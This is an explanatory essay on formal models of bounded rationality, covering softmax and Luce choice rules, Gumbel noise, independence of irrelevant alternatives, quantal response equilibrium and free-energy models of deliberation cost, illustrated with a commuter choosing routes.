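# Models of bounded agents: noisy choice, capacity-limited planning and misspecified internal models

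## What is a bounded agent, and where can its limits be placed?

A bounded agent has too little computation, attention, memory or knowledge to always find the best action. People, firms, animals and computer programs are bounded agents. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, mostly describes an ideal agent that has a correct model of its situation, works out what every available action would lead to, and takes the best one. Models of bounded agents relax some part of this ideal, and economists, psychologists and computer scientists relax different parts. The choice matters because two models can predict the same behavior in an agent's current situation but different behavior when that situation changes.

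### The benchmark agent

The ideal agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers over the possible states of the world, weighted by probability: EU(a) = Σ p(s) u(s,a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical argument for this benchmark. Suppose an agent can rank any two gambles without going in circles, regards no outcome as infinitely better than another, and does not reverse a preference when the same third gamble is mixed into both options. Then the agent's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. The difficulties start with finding the best option, which the theorem does not cover.

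A commuter chooses each morning between a bridge, a tunnel and a back road. The bridge is worth 4 if it is clear and 0 if it is jammed, and the commuter believes that the chance of a jam is 0.25. The tunnel is always worth 2 and the back road is always worth 0. The bridge is therefore worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3 on average, more than either alternative, so the benchmark agent takes it every day. The agent gets nothing about one morning in four, but under the benchmark this counts as bad luck rather than a mistake.

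A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The benchmark's policy puts probability 1 on the bridge. A commuter who takes the bridge on 70% of mornings, the tunnel on 20% and the back road on 10% earns 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.5 points on average, half a point less than the benchmark's 3.

The standard description of sequential choices is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards, and a discount factor that shrinks delayed rewards. The repeated commute is a simple MDP with one state (at home in the morning), three actions, a guaranteed return to the same state the next day, and a discount factor of, say, 0.9 per day. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. If the commuter will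 use the tunnel from tomorrow onwards, the future is worth 18 today, so the bridge has an action value of 21, the tunnel 20 and the back road 18. If the commuter will use the bridge from tomorrow onwards, the figures are 30, 29 and 27. The gaps between routes stay the same only because today's route doesn't affect tomorrow's situation, whereas in most planning problems today's action does.

Two more quantities describe policies themselves. The first is entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Its unit here is the nat (about 1.44 bits). Always taking the bridge has entropy 0, the 70/20/10 policy has entropy 0.80, and choosing among the three routes with equal probability has entropy ln 3, or about 1.10.

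The KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far a distribution p departs from another distribution q. Here q will usually be a default policy, the agent's starting habit. If the commuter's habit is to pick each of the three routes with equal probability, the policy "always take the bridge" has a divergence of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. If the habit is to take the tunnel on 80% of mornings and each other route on 10%, the same policy has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The divergence is infinite for any policy that uses an action with probability zero under the default.

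### Three places for a limit

The most obvious place to put a limit is the final choice. The commuter knows that the routes are worth 3, 2 and 0 but sometimes takes a worse one anyway. Modellers usually describe this noise with softmax choice, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value, so the commuter takes the tunnel more often than the back road.

A limit can also be placed on the search for a policy. Finding or carrying out a better policy takes time and effort, and past some point it isn't worth it. The philosopher Thomas Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes this as V(π) = U(π) − C(π), where V is the overall value of a way of deciding, U is how well it does at the task, and C is the resources it takes to run. Suppose the tunnel is the commuter's habit and takes no thought, while choosing the bridge takes planning that lowers its value by 1.2. The bridge's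 overall value is then 1.8 and the tunnel's is 2, so the commuter does better by staying with the habit. Icard's examples of C include the energy that neurons consume, the steps of a computation, and more abstract measures from information theory. Free-energy models use one of these abstract measures, the KL divergence from the default policy.

The last place to put the limit is the agent's model of the world. Suppose the true chance of a jam is 0.6. The bridge is then worth 1.6, less than the tunnel, and a commuter who believes the chance is 0.25 loses 0.4 a day on average, even with flawless reasoning. Less noise in the commuter's choices or more time to think would not help. Experience might, provided that the true process is among the hypotheses the commuter considers. If jams actually come in runs, and the commuter only considers hypotheses on which each day is an independent draw, the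 model is misspecified and no amount of data will correct it. An agent that suspects its model is misspecified can plan robustly, choosing the policy with the best worst-case result across the models it considers plausible.

One agent can have all of these limits at once, and their effects do not simply add up. Removing one limit can leave the agent worse off if another remains. For example, a commuter who only half overcomes the tunnel habit uses the bridge and the tunnel equally often. If the chance of a jam really is 0.25, the remaining habit lowers the commuter's payoff from 3 to 2.5. If the chance is 0.6 and the commuter underestimates it, the habit raises the payoff from 1.6 to 1.8.

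### Simon's bounded rationality

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the subject its name. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* set out to replace the all-knowing decision-maker of economics with one whose information and computing capacity real organisms could have. The classical rules require a definite payoff for every outcome, a consistent ranking of all payoffs and, usually, a probability for each outcome. Simon found no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity. He also treated some of an agent's own limits as part of the problem it faces. Part of what theorists call the environment, he wrote, may lie "within the skin of the biological organism", since a limit on computing speed constrains a choice just as a limit on running speed does.

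Simon's alternative is satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level, searches, and stops at an option that meets it. In one of the paper's versions, every possible outcome of the option has to be satisfactory. Under this rule, a commuter with an aspiration level of 2 takes the tunnel, because the bridge might yield 0. The rule ignores probabilities, so the commuter would take the tunnel even if the bridge jammed only once in a thousand days. With an aspiration level of 3, no route is satisfactory, so the commuter would look for a new route or lower the aspiration level.

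Searching for a good enough option can take far less computation than searching for the best one. In two chess positions that Simon tried, a sequence of sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ legal variations, but finding a clearly winning line required examining fewer than 100. But the agent's choice is harder to predict. When several options are good enough, the choice depends on which one the agent looks at first, and Simon admitted that he had no theory of that.

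In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon traced the failures of omniscience largely to not knowing all the alternatives, being uncertain about outside events, and being unable to calculate consequences. He did not list random slips at the moment of choice. The lecture also shows how a limit on computation can lead to a limit in the agent's model. A decision maker who cannot solve the real problem can look for a satisfactory answer to it, or can deliberately use a simplified, inaccurate model whose best answer is computable. Simon and his colleagues took the second approach when they planned a factory's production by assuming that all costs were quadratic. The optimal rule then became linear and needed only expected sales, not their whole distribution. This rule was optimal under the assumed costs, but at best satisfactory for the real factory.

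### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian wanted a stricter standard than satisficing. They granted that satisficing describes many actual decision makers, but objected that it offers no general account of how a limited agent should be built. They also objected to the usual standard in artificial intelligence, which counts a program as rational if it eventually returns the right answer. A chess program can meet that standard even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

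They propose looking for the best program instead of the best action. The definition starts with a machine M, the set L of programs that M can run, and a set E of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the average utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program l in L that maximises V. The definition needs no separate penalty for computing time, because the world changes while the machine computes and V already reflects the result. It also doesn't require anything the machine cannot do, because it compares only programs that the machine can run.

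A toy case from the paper shows how this changes the answer. An agent has three decision rules, with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If it must act at exactly 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 0.5 rule. If the deadline instead falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds, the 0.7 rule finishes in time on 30% of occasions and, run alone, has an expected quality of 0.21. The 0.5 rule finishes half the time, so its expected quality is 0.25, higher than that of the more accurate rule.

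The standard objection is that finding the best program is often harder than the original task, so the theory seems to replace an excessive demand on the agent with a larger one. Icard answers that the agent does not have to solve this problem, because a theorist or designer uses it to judge the agent from outside. That seems right for design and evaluation. It is less useful for predicting people, as Icard concedes, because the prediction needs some process, such as learning or evolution, that could plausibly have found a good program. Simon denied that the study of bounded rationality was the study of optimisation.

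### Describing, advising and designing

Part of this disagreement arises because the models serve different purposes. A description of commuters succeeds if it predicts how often they take the tunnel. Advice succeeds if a commuter can follow it and does better as a result. A design succeeds if the program performs well on its actual hardware in the environments where it will be used.

People often confuse these uses. A softmax model may fit a commuter who takes the tunnel on 20% of mornings, but nobody should advise the commuter to do that. The opposite mistake is to treat good advice as a description of what people do. For example, people buy less of a good when its price rises, which many had taken as support for utility maximisation. The economist Gary Becker, quoted in Simon's lecture, showed that many other decision rules, some quite irrational, produce the same pattern, because a price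 change alters what people can afford.

Simon's aims widened between the 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which offers a model for "the description of rational choice", and the published version, which adds that such definitions might have normative value and might guide the design of computing equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes advice from the standard used to judge it. Peano's axioms, for example, are the standard for arithmetic but would be a terrible way to teach it to children. Likewise, expected utility can be the standard for judging a commuter's choices even if the commuter should never try to compute it.

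### Error, or a kind of rationality?

The term "bounded rationality" has had two meanings for decades. It can mean the study of how people fall short of the ideal. Becker called any deviation from utility maximisation irrational, which, as Simon noted, makes bounded rationality a form of irrationality by definition. The term can also mean a standard in its own right. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, a model of bounded rationality should explain why a behaviour is in some sense the best that a limited agent can do.

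In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein (2018) says that a model of bounded rationality must include a reasoning procedure that makes sense and resembles what people are seen to do. The procedure need not be optimal, but deviating from optimality is not enough by itself. Noise alone therefore does not qualify unless the modeller can say what process generates it.

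Psychologists have had the same dispute over experimental data. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told several hundred people about a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, and about a witness, right 80% of the time, who identified the cab in an accident as blue. Asked how likely it was that the cab was blue, people typically answered 80%, but Bayes' rule gives 41%. Kahneman and Tversky classed such answers as biases. Gigerenzer, who studies simple rules of thumb, replied that their programme is wrong to treat every bias as an error, because some biases serve people well in the environments they live in. Kahneman and Tversky thought the disagreement was only about terminology.

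The answer of 80% in the cab problem can be wrong and still come from a habit that would be hard to replace. But the claim that a behaviour is the best available under a limit is a factual claim that can be false. To support it, the modeller has to measure or fix in advance how much the agent's resource use counts against it, because any blunder can be made to look optimal if the modeller is free to choose this penalty. Icard points out a partial safeguard. Researchers often estimate the exchange rate between resource use and utility from data, but they have to apply the same rate to every program the agent could have run.

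## What does softmax choice assume about mistakes?

Under softmax choice, also called Boltzmann or logit choice, the agent takes action a with probability exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the agent favors higher-valued actions. At β = 0 the commuter takes each of the three routes equally often, and as β grows the commuter's behavior approaches that of the benchmark agent, who always takes the bridge. At β = 1, the values of 3, 2 and 0 give weights of 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the commuter takes the bridge with probability 0.705, the tunnel with probability 0.259 and the back road with probability 0.035. The average payoff is 2.64, compared with 3 for the benchmark agent.

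Many other formulas would also give better routes a higher probability. People usually justify softmax with two derivations, one from the pattern of an agent's choices and one from the noise behind them.

### Luce's choice axiom

In a 1959 monograph, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce worked from choice frequencies alone. Under his choice axiom, the ratio of two options' probabilities does not change when someone adds or removes other options. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If the back road closes, the commuter at β = 1 is still 2.72 times as likely to take the bridge as the tunnel, and their probabilities rise to 0.731 and 0.269. Luce proved that choices obey the axiom exactly when each option i has a positive weight vᵢ and its probability is vᵢ/Σvⱼ.

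Softmax is only one case of Luce's rule, because the weights can depend on the values in other ways. Suppose each route's weight is its value plus 1. The weights are then 4, 3 and 1, and the commuter takes the bridge half the time. If the city starts giving every commuter a daily bonus worth 10 points regardless of route, the weights become 14, 13 and 11, and the commuter takes the bridge only 37% of the time, although the bonus gives no reason to switch. To rule this out, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) assumes that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.

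Let ψ(d) be the probability ratio of two options whose values differ by d. The ratio of bridge to back road equals the ratio of bridge to tunnel times the ratio of tunnel to back road, so ψ(3) = ψ(1)ψ(2). The same holds for any gaps d₁ and d₂, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0, which gives softmax. The argument needs at least three options, because with two, any increasing function of the gap would work as long as the two probabilities add up to 1.

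Researchers can test Luce's rule even when their data cover only some of the possible menus. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* gives the exact condition, which compares products of choice frequencies around cycles of options. In the simplest case, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of choosing the bridge over the tunnel, the tunnel over the back road and the back road over the bridge. The result must equal the product of the probabilities of the three opposite choices. For the commuter at β = 1, both products are 0.031.

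### Gumbel noise

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed an older approach in 1927. Each option has a fixed value, but the agent perceives that value plus a random error and chooses the option that looks best at that moment. Economists call this a random utility model. Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors. Softmax results from independent errors with a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Its density looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail.

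*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof that treats the choice as a race. If Y is an exponentially distributed waiting time, then −ln Y has a Gumbel distribution. Adding a value u to it gives −ln(Y/eᵘ), so the option that looks best has the shortest waiting time Y/eᵘ. The options are then like three alarm clocks that ring at random, at average rates of 20.1, 7.4 and 1 times an hour. The chance that the bridge's clock rings first is its share of the total rate, 20.1/28.5, or 0.705.

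For other values of β, the errors are 1/β times as large as at β = 1. The textbook chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of a Gumbel error, which is π²/(6β²) at this scale. At β = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.28 points, more than the gap between the bridge and the tunnel.

Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley had already shown that Gumbel noise produces Luce's rule, and the economist Daniel McFadden later made the model a standard tool for studying travel and other choices. In the early 1970s, McFadden and Yellott independently proved versions of the converse, under extra technical conditions that Yellott's 1977 paper removed. Only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom if the errors are independent and identically distributed and the experiment includes choices among three options as well as pairs. If the experiment includes only pairs, other distributions also satisfy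 the axiom. Thurstone's normal noise makes almost the same predictions as Gumbel noise for pairs, so experiments that offer people two options at a time provide little evidence about which model is right.

Yellott also found a weaker condition that only the Gumbel distribution satisfies. Suppose a person can choose coffee, tea or milk, and is then offered ten identical cups of each. The chance of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. With k cups of each drink, the choice depends only on the best-looking cup of each. The largest of k Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single error plus a constant, and the constant cancels because it is the same for every drink. The largest of many normal errors varies less than a single error, so a chooser with normal errors would become more consistent just because there were more cups.

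If the commuter is asked for the worst route instead of the best, and names the one with the lowest perceived value, the choices no longer follow Luce's rule. This is because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric, so reversing the sign of the noise changes its distribution. At β = 1 the commuter would name the back road 86.8% of the time, whereas softmax applied to the negative values gives 84.4%. Luce proved in 1959 that no noise distribution of this kind could satisfy his axiom for both questions, except when all options are equally likely. The difference here is small, but it means that a softmax fit to choices of the best option does not settle what the same noise implies for choices of the worst.

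### Random slips and systematic bias

Under the independence assumption, the commuter's error in judging the bridge this morning is unrelated to their error in judging the tunnel, or in judging the bridge tomorrow. Softmax also makes large mistakes less likely than small ones. In a choice between two options at β = 1, the agent picks the worse one 27% of the time if it is worse by 1 point, 12% if it is worse by 2 and 5% if it is worse by 3.

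Other models of noise lack this feature. An agent following the ε-greedy rule from reinforcement learning takes the best action except on a fraction ε of occasions, when it picks at random. With ε = 0.1, the commuter takes the tunnel and the back road on 3.3% of mornings each, although the back road is much worse. If the bridge closes, the tunnel becomes 19 times as likely as the back road, so the rule violates IIA. Under softmax at β = 1, the tunnel is 7.4 times as likely as the back road whether or not the bridge is open.

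Softmax error rates do not depend on how hard the problem is. Implausibly, a commuter who reads "3 points" and "2 points" off a sign makes as many mistakes as one who has to work out the same two values from timetables, tolls and traffic reports. One repair lets the noise depend on how long the agent thinks. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) gives the conditions under which choices at every deliberation time fit a softmax model with fixed utilities, a fixed bias towards each option and a noise level that changes with time. If there is no such bias and ten more minutes of thought raise β from 1 to 2, the bridge's share rises from 0.705 to 0.879. This model describes the effect of thinking but does not explain why some problems need more of it. Softmax can also be derived from a cost of processing information, which gives β another interpretation.

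The most important restriction is that a softmax model using the true values always makes the best option the most likely choice, so it can't describe an agent whose bias leads it to choose a worse option most of the time. For example, a commuter who puts the chance of a jam at 0.25 when it is really 0.6 takes the bridge on 70.5% of mornings, although it is worth only 1.6. With the true values, softmax predicts 37.1% for the bridge and 55.4% for the tunnel at β = 1, and no positive β makes the bridge more likely than the tunnel.

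Bias can also come from the way people plan. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) consider someone who crosses a city by choosing between familiar methods, such as walking and taking a taxi, and might never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. An observer who attributed every departure from the best plan to softmax noise could wrongly infer that the person likes sitting in taxis. In the paper's main example, a taxi driver reaches a landmark by driving to a familiar workplace just beyond it and coming back. Cundy and Filan keep softmax but apply it to whole routines like this one as well as to single moves. Their model can therefore treat a detour repeated on trip after trip as a habit instead of a series of random mistakes.

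### Pitis's axioms: chance and choice

Luce wanted to describe how people choose, whereas Pitis uses similar axioms to say how an agent should choose. This brings softmax into conflict with expected utility theory. The softmax policy maximises average payoff plus 1/β times the policy's entropy. At β = 1, the commuter's average payoff is 2.64 and the entropy is 0.71, a total of 3.35. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom says that mixing the same third gamble equally into two options doesn't change which is preferred. It implies that a gamble is worth the weighted average of its outcomes, so the commuter's policy is worth only 2.64, with nothing added for entropy.

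Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. A jam is chance, because the world imposes it on the commuter, who should value it by averaging. Selecting a route is choice. Suppose a machine assigned the commuter a route each morning with the same probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The commuter would take each route as often as before, but Pitis holds that an agent should prefer choosing to being assigned, or at least be indifferent, because an agent that chooses can still change its mind. The entropy term is then the value of choosing a route rather than having it assigned.

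The independence axiom therefore applies only to chance, and different axioms apply to choice. Policy IIA is the condition used above, that the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference in their values. Monotonicity requires that better actions have higher probabilities, and that improving an action never makes the whole menu worse. These conditions determine the choice probabilities but not the value of a menu. Value IIA connects the two by requiring that an action's probability depend only on how much the menu's value would fall if that action were removed.

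Together the axioms imply that a menu's value is (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), which is 3.35 for the three routes. (Applying this formula at every step of a longer problem gives the soft Bellman equation.) Removing the bridge lowers the value by 1.22, to 2.13, and the probability of taking the bridge is 1 − exp(−1.22) = 0.705. Removing the tunnel instead lowers the value by 0.30, and the probability of taking the tunnel is 1 − exp(−0.30) = 0.26.

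Pitis acknowledges that much of the argument depends on Value IIA. Without it or an equivalent assumption, an agent could choose by softmax and still value its menu at the plain average. Value IIA excludes such an agent. If several routes are equally good, removing one leaves the average unchanged, so the loss is zero whether there were two routes or ten. But the agent would have chosen that route with probability 1/2 in the first case and 1/10 in the second.

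But the plain average seems a reasonable way to value the position of someone who simply makes slips. Closing the back road raises the noisy commuter's average payoff from 2.64 to 2.73, because it removes one way to go wrong. A commuter who knew this might prefer to have it closed. Pitis's axioms rule out that preference, since under them an extra option never lowers the value of a menu. The axioms give no reason to think that people's actual slips are rational. They support softmax for a designer who has already decided that an agent should value its own ability to choose, and Pitis concedes that they don't explain why it should.

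### Why choice data cannot fix β

None of these axioms determines β, and choice data cannot determine it without a fixed scale for utility, because the formula contains only the product of β and the values. Doubling every payoff, so that the routes are worth 6, 4 and 0, and halving β to 0.5 leaves the shares at 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. An observer can use these shares to calculate the gaps in value multiplied by β. Since ln(0.705/0.259) is 1 and ln(0.259/0.035) is 2, the tunnel beats the back road by twice as much as the bridge beats the tunnel. But the observer cannot separate how much the commuter cares about the routes from how carefully the commuter chooses.

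Statisticians conventionally set the noise scale to 1 and measure utility in the resulting units, as Bierlaire does in *Logit with multiple alternatives*. The convention is harmless for predicting choices, but it can mislead anyone who compares people. A commuter with a higher estimated β than another may be less noisy or may have more at stake. An experiment with known money payoffs provides a common unit, although the comparison still assumes that an extra pound matters equally to both people.

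### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to IIA goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu, who reviewed Luce's book in 1960. The usual version, which Germán Rodríguez includes in his course notes, concerns buses. Suppose half the people in a town take the train, half take the bus, and every bus is red. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Presumably half the people still take the train. Under IIA, however, the train and the red bus must remain equally popular, and the blue bus is as good as the red one, so each gets a third. The train loses a third of its passengers because of some paint. (Cundy and Filan write that softmax violates IIA, but softmax satisfies it, and that is what causes the trouble.)

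The same thing happens to the commuter if a navigation app lists the bridge twice, once for each lane. At β = 1, the bridge's total share rises from 0.705 to 0.827, as if its value had increased by ln 2, or 0.69 points, and the tunnel's share falls from 0.259 to 0.152. This happens because softmax draws an independent error for each lane, which gives the bridge two chances to look best. Someone who overestimates the bridge this morning should overestimate both lanes. Yellott's tray of drinks avoided the problem only because it had the same number of copies of every drink.

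Counting the bridge once works for exact copies, but most real options are similar without being identical, so the modeller has to decide how similar options must be to count as one. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrases. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model with normal errors that can be correlated across options, though it lacks softmax's simple formula.

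McFadden's nested logit keeps more of the formula. The modeller groups similar options into nests, and the agent in effect chooses a nest and then an option within it. The choice within nest k is softmax with its own inverse temperature βₖ. The value of the nest is (1/βₖ) ln Σ exp(βₖQ), summed over its options, and the agent chooses among nests by softmax with inverse temperature μ. Suppose the two bridge lanes share a nest, each other route has its own, and μ = 1. If βₖ is also 1, the model reduces to ordinary softmax and the bridge's share is still 0.827. If βₖ is 5, the share is 0.733, and as βₖ grows it approaches the original 0.705. A higher βₖ means that the errors for the two lanes are more correlated, so listing the second lane adds less to the bridge's share. The modeller has to choose the nests and estimate βₖ, however, and some options don't fit neatly into separate nests because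 they resemble different alternatives in different ways. A bridge might have a toll like the tunnel's and a view like the back road's.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) replaces the groups with a measure of similarity. It models how people move through space, where possible paths form a continuum with no natural list of options. Its rule divides each path's softmax weight by that path's total similarity to all available paths, including itself. If the similarity between the two bridge lanes is 1, each counts for half and the bridge's share returns to 0.705. If the similarity is 0.5, each lane's weight is divided by 1.5 and the bridge's share is 0.761.

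Bobu and colleagues tested LESS on 77 people recruited online, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group of 40 chose between a path on the left and a mirror-image path on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other 37 people saw the same two paths plus two more on the right. Softmax predicted that only 23% of this second group would go left, while LESS predicted that the share would stay at 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% went left. That differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, the sample is too small to show that the extra paths had no effect, because the 41% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points and the 47.5% is also an estimate from a small group. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted. LESS also depends on choosing the right features for measuring similarity,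 as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge.

IIA might also fail for reasons other than similarity between options. In normalisation models, which come from neuroscience, the brain scales each option's value by a quantity that depends on the other options. Adding an option can then change the gap between two others, and hence the odds between them, even if it resembles neither. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) cite an experiment that confirmed several of these models' predictions, and a comparison in which normalisation explained choices better than a model with correlated normal errors. Glimcher helped to develop the normalisation approach and co-authored both studies, so independent replications would be stronger evidence than another test by the same group.

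### Noise in games

When several noisy agents interact, each one's mistakes change what the others' options are worth. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, 1995) defines an equilibrium in which every player responds noisily to expected payoffs that take everyone else's noise into account.

Suppose two commuters choose routes, and the bridge jams exactly when both take it. If the other commuter takes the bridge with probability p, the bridge is worth 4(1 − p). In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where nobody makes mistakes, each commuter takes the bridge half the time and the tunnel otherwise. With softmax noise at β = 1, p must satisfy p = exp(4(1 − p)) / [exp(4(1 − p)) + e² + 1]. Each commuter then takes the bridge with probability 0.484, the tunnel with probability 0.454 and the back road with probability 0.061. The bridge is worth 2.06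 instead of 2 because the other commuter is slightly less likely to be on it.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a quantal response equilibrium always exists, and that the softmax version approaches Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish. They also fitted the softmax version to data from several experiments. Later researchers found that quantal response equilibrium often fits experimental games well, which raised the question of what a good fit proves.

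Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that the model can fit any behaviour in any single game if the researcher places no restrictions on the distribution of the noise, so a good fit may prove nothing. For example, noise that adds 4 points to the back road on 90% of mornings, subtracts 36 points on the rest and leaves the other routes alone averages zero. Yet it allows an equilibrium in which each commuter takes the back road, the worst route, on 90% of mornings and the bridge on the other 10%. The bridge is then worth 3.6 points, which is less than the 4 points that the back road usually appears to offer.

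The softmax version rules this out, because its errors are independent and have the same Gumbel distribution for every route. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey (2005) proposed a weaker restriction, which requires only that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and choose an action more often when its payoff rises. A researcher can also estimate β in one game and use it to predict behaviour in another with payoffs in the same units. This is a harder test than fitting a new β to every game, which could make the same commuter count as careful in one game and careless in another.

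## How does a cost of information produce a choice rule?

An agent that perceives every value correctly can still choose by a softmax rule. Suppose the agent starts from a habit, and moving away from it requires deliberation, which has a cost. If that cost has a particular logarithmic form, the agent's best policy is a softmax rule weighted towards the habit. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) derives this form of the cost by treating deliberation as a search.

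### Deliberation as search

The agent draws options at random from a set it considers worth looking at and stops when it draws an acceptable one. If a fraction p of the set is acceptable, the search takes 1/p draws on average. Ortega and colleagues assume that the cost of a search depends only on p, varies continuously with it, and is higher when p is smaller. They also assume that costs add up across stages, so narrowing 1,000 options to 100 and then to 10 costs as much in total as narrowing 1,000 to 10 directly.

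Fractions multiply across stages while costs add, so the cost function f must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). The only functions that satisfy this and the other conditions are f(p) = −(1/β) ln p, with β > 0. The cost is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

Additivity isn't an obvious assumption when each draw has a cost. Going from 1,000 options to 10 directly takes 100 draws on average, but two stages of 10 draws each take only 20. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, offer a better reason for the logarithm. They prove that, for a broad family of cost functions, splitting a decision into steps never raises the total cost and often lowers it, which means that a cleverer search would save resources. Only the KL divergence (or a multiple of it) always gives the same total however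 the agent splits the decision, so they suggest that it measures the part of the cost that no cleverer search can remove. For example, an agent needs at least ten yes-or-no questions to find one option among 1,024, and an agent that checks the options one by one needs far more. On this reading, the logarithm is a lower limit, and a real agent's cost may be much higher.

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) also gives a physical argument for the logarithm, taken from the physics of computation. Squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −ln p. The paper extends this formula to setting a coin, a door or a train to a chosen position, each with its own conversion factor between information and energy. The argument supports the logarithmic form of the cost but does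 not determine the conversion factor for a commuter's brain.

### From search to free energy

Now suppose the commuter's default policy, q, is to take the back road on 80% of mornings and the bridge and the tunnel on 10% each. Ortega and colleagues describe deliberation as keeping some fraction of each option's default probability and discarding the rest. Say the commuter keeps all of the bridge's 0.1, a fraction e⁻¹ (0.368) of the tunnel's 0.1, and a fraction e⁻³ (0.050) of the back road's 0.8. The amounts kept add up to 0.177, and the shares of that total are 0.566 for the bridge, 0.208 for the tunnel and 0.226 for the back road.

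At β = 1, the cost of this search is −ln 0.177, or 1.734, which is the sum of two parts. The first part, 0.885, is the average route cost over the commuter's final choices. A route's cost is −ln of the fraction kept, which is 0 for the bridge, 1 for the tunnel and 3 for the back road. The second part, 0.849, is the KL divergence of the final policy from the default.

Ortega and colleagues then define an option's utility as a constant minus that option's own cost. With a constant of 3, the utilities are 3, 2 and 0, which are the values of the three routes. Minimising the search cost then amounts to maximising

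F(p) = Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

This is the free energy, the expected utility minus a charge for departing from the default.

The weakest step in the derivation is defining an option's utility as the negative of its search cost. The axioms about search imply a logarithm, but they do not imply this definition. The bridge is worth 3 because of the traffic on it, however easily the commuter thinks of it. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, avoid this step by taking the utilities as given. They subtract a general cost of moving from the default to the final policy, and assume that this cost is the same whether the agent decides in one step or several. That assumption leaves only the KL divergence, so they reach the same objective while utility keeps its ordinary meaning.

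### The best policy under the charge

The policy that maximises free energy is

p\*(a) = q(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ q(b) exp(βU(b)).

Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution. It maximizes the objective because the objective can be written as F(p) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(p‖p\*), where only the last term depends on p. That term is zero when p = p\* and lowers F for every other policy.

For the commuter at β = 1, the weights are 0.1 × 20.1, 0.1 × 7.4 and 0.8 × 1, which give the same shares as before. The average payoff is 2.115 and the KL cost is 0.849 nats, so the free energy is 1.266. Sticking to the habit has zero KL cost but a free energy of only 0.5. Always taking the bridge has a payoff of 3 and a KL cost of ln 10, or 2.303, so its free energy is 0.697. With this KL cost, the commuter does best by taking the bridge often but not always.

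The maximum, (1/β) ln Z, is also the certainty equivalent of the choice: the commuter would be indifferent between choosing among the three routes and getting a sure 1.266. The certainty equivalent approaches 0.5, the average under the habit, as β falls to zero, and approaches 3 as β grows. It never exceeds the value of the best route, whereas the menu value in Pitis's theory was 3.35 for the same three routes. If the default is uniform, the policy is ordinary softmax and the certainty equivalent is exactly ln 3 below the menu value.

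### How an agent could make this choice

Calculating Z requires the utility of every option, which an agent with limited computation wants to avoid. Ortega and colleagues show that the agent can produce the right choice probabilities without calculating Z, by using rejection sampling. The agent draws an option from the default, looks up its utility U, and accepts it with probability exp(β(U − U\*)), where U\* is a target at least as high as the best utility. If it rejects the option, it draws again.

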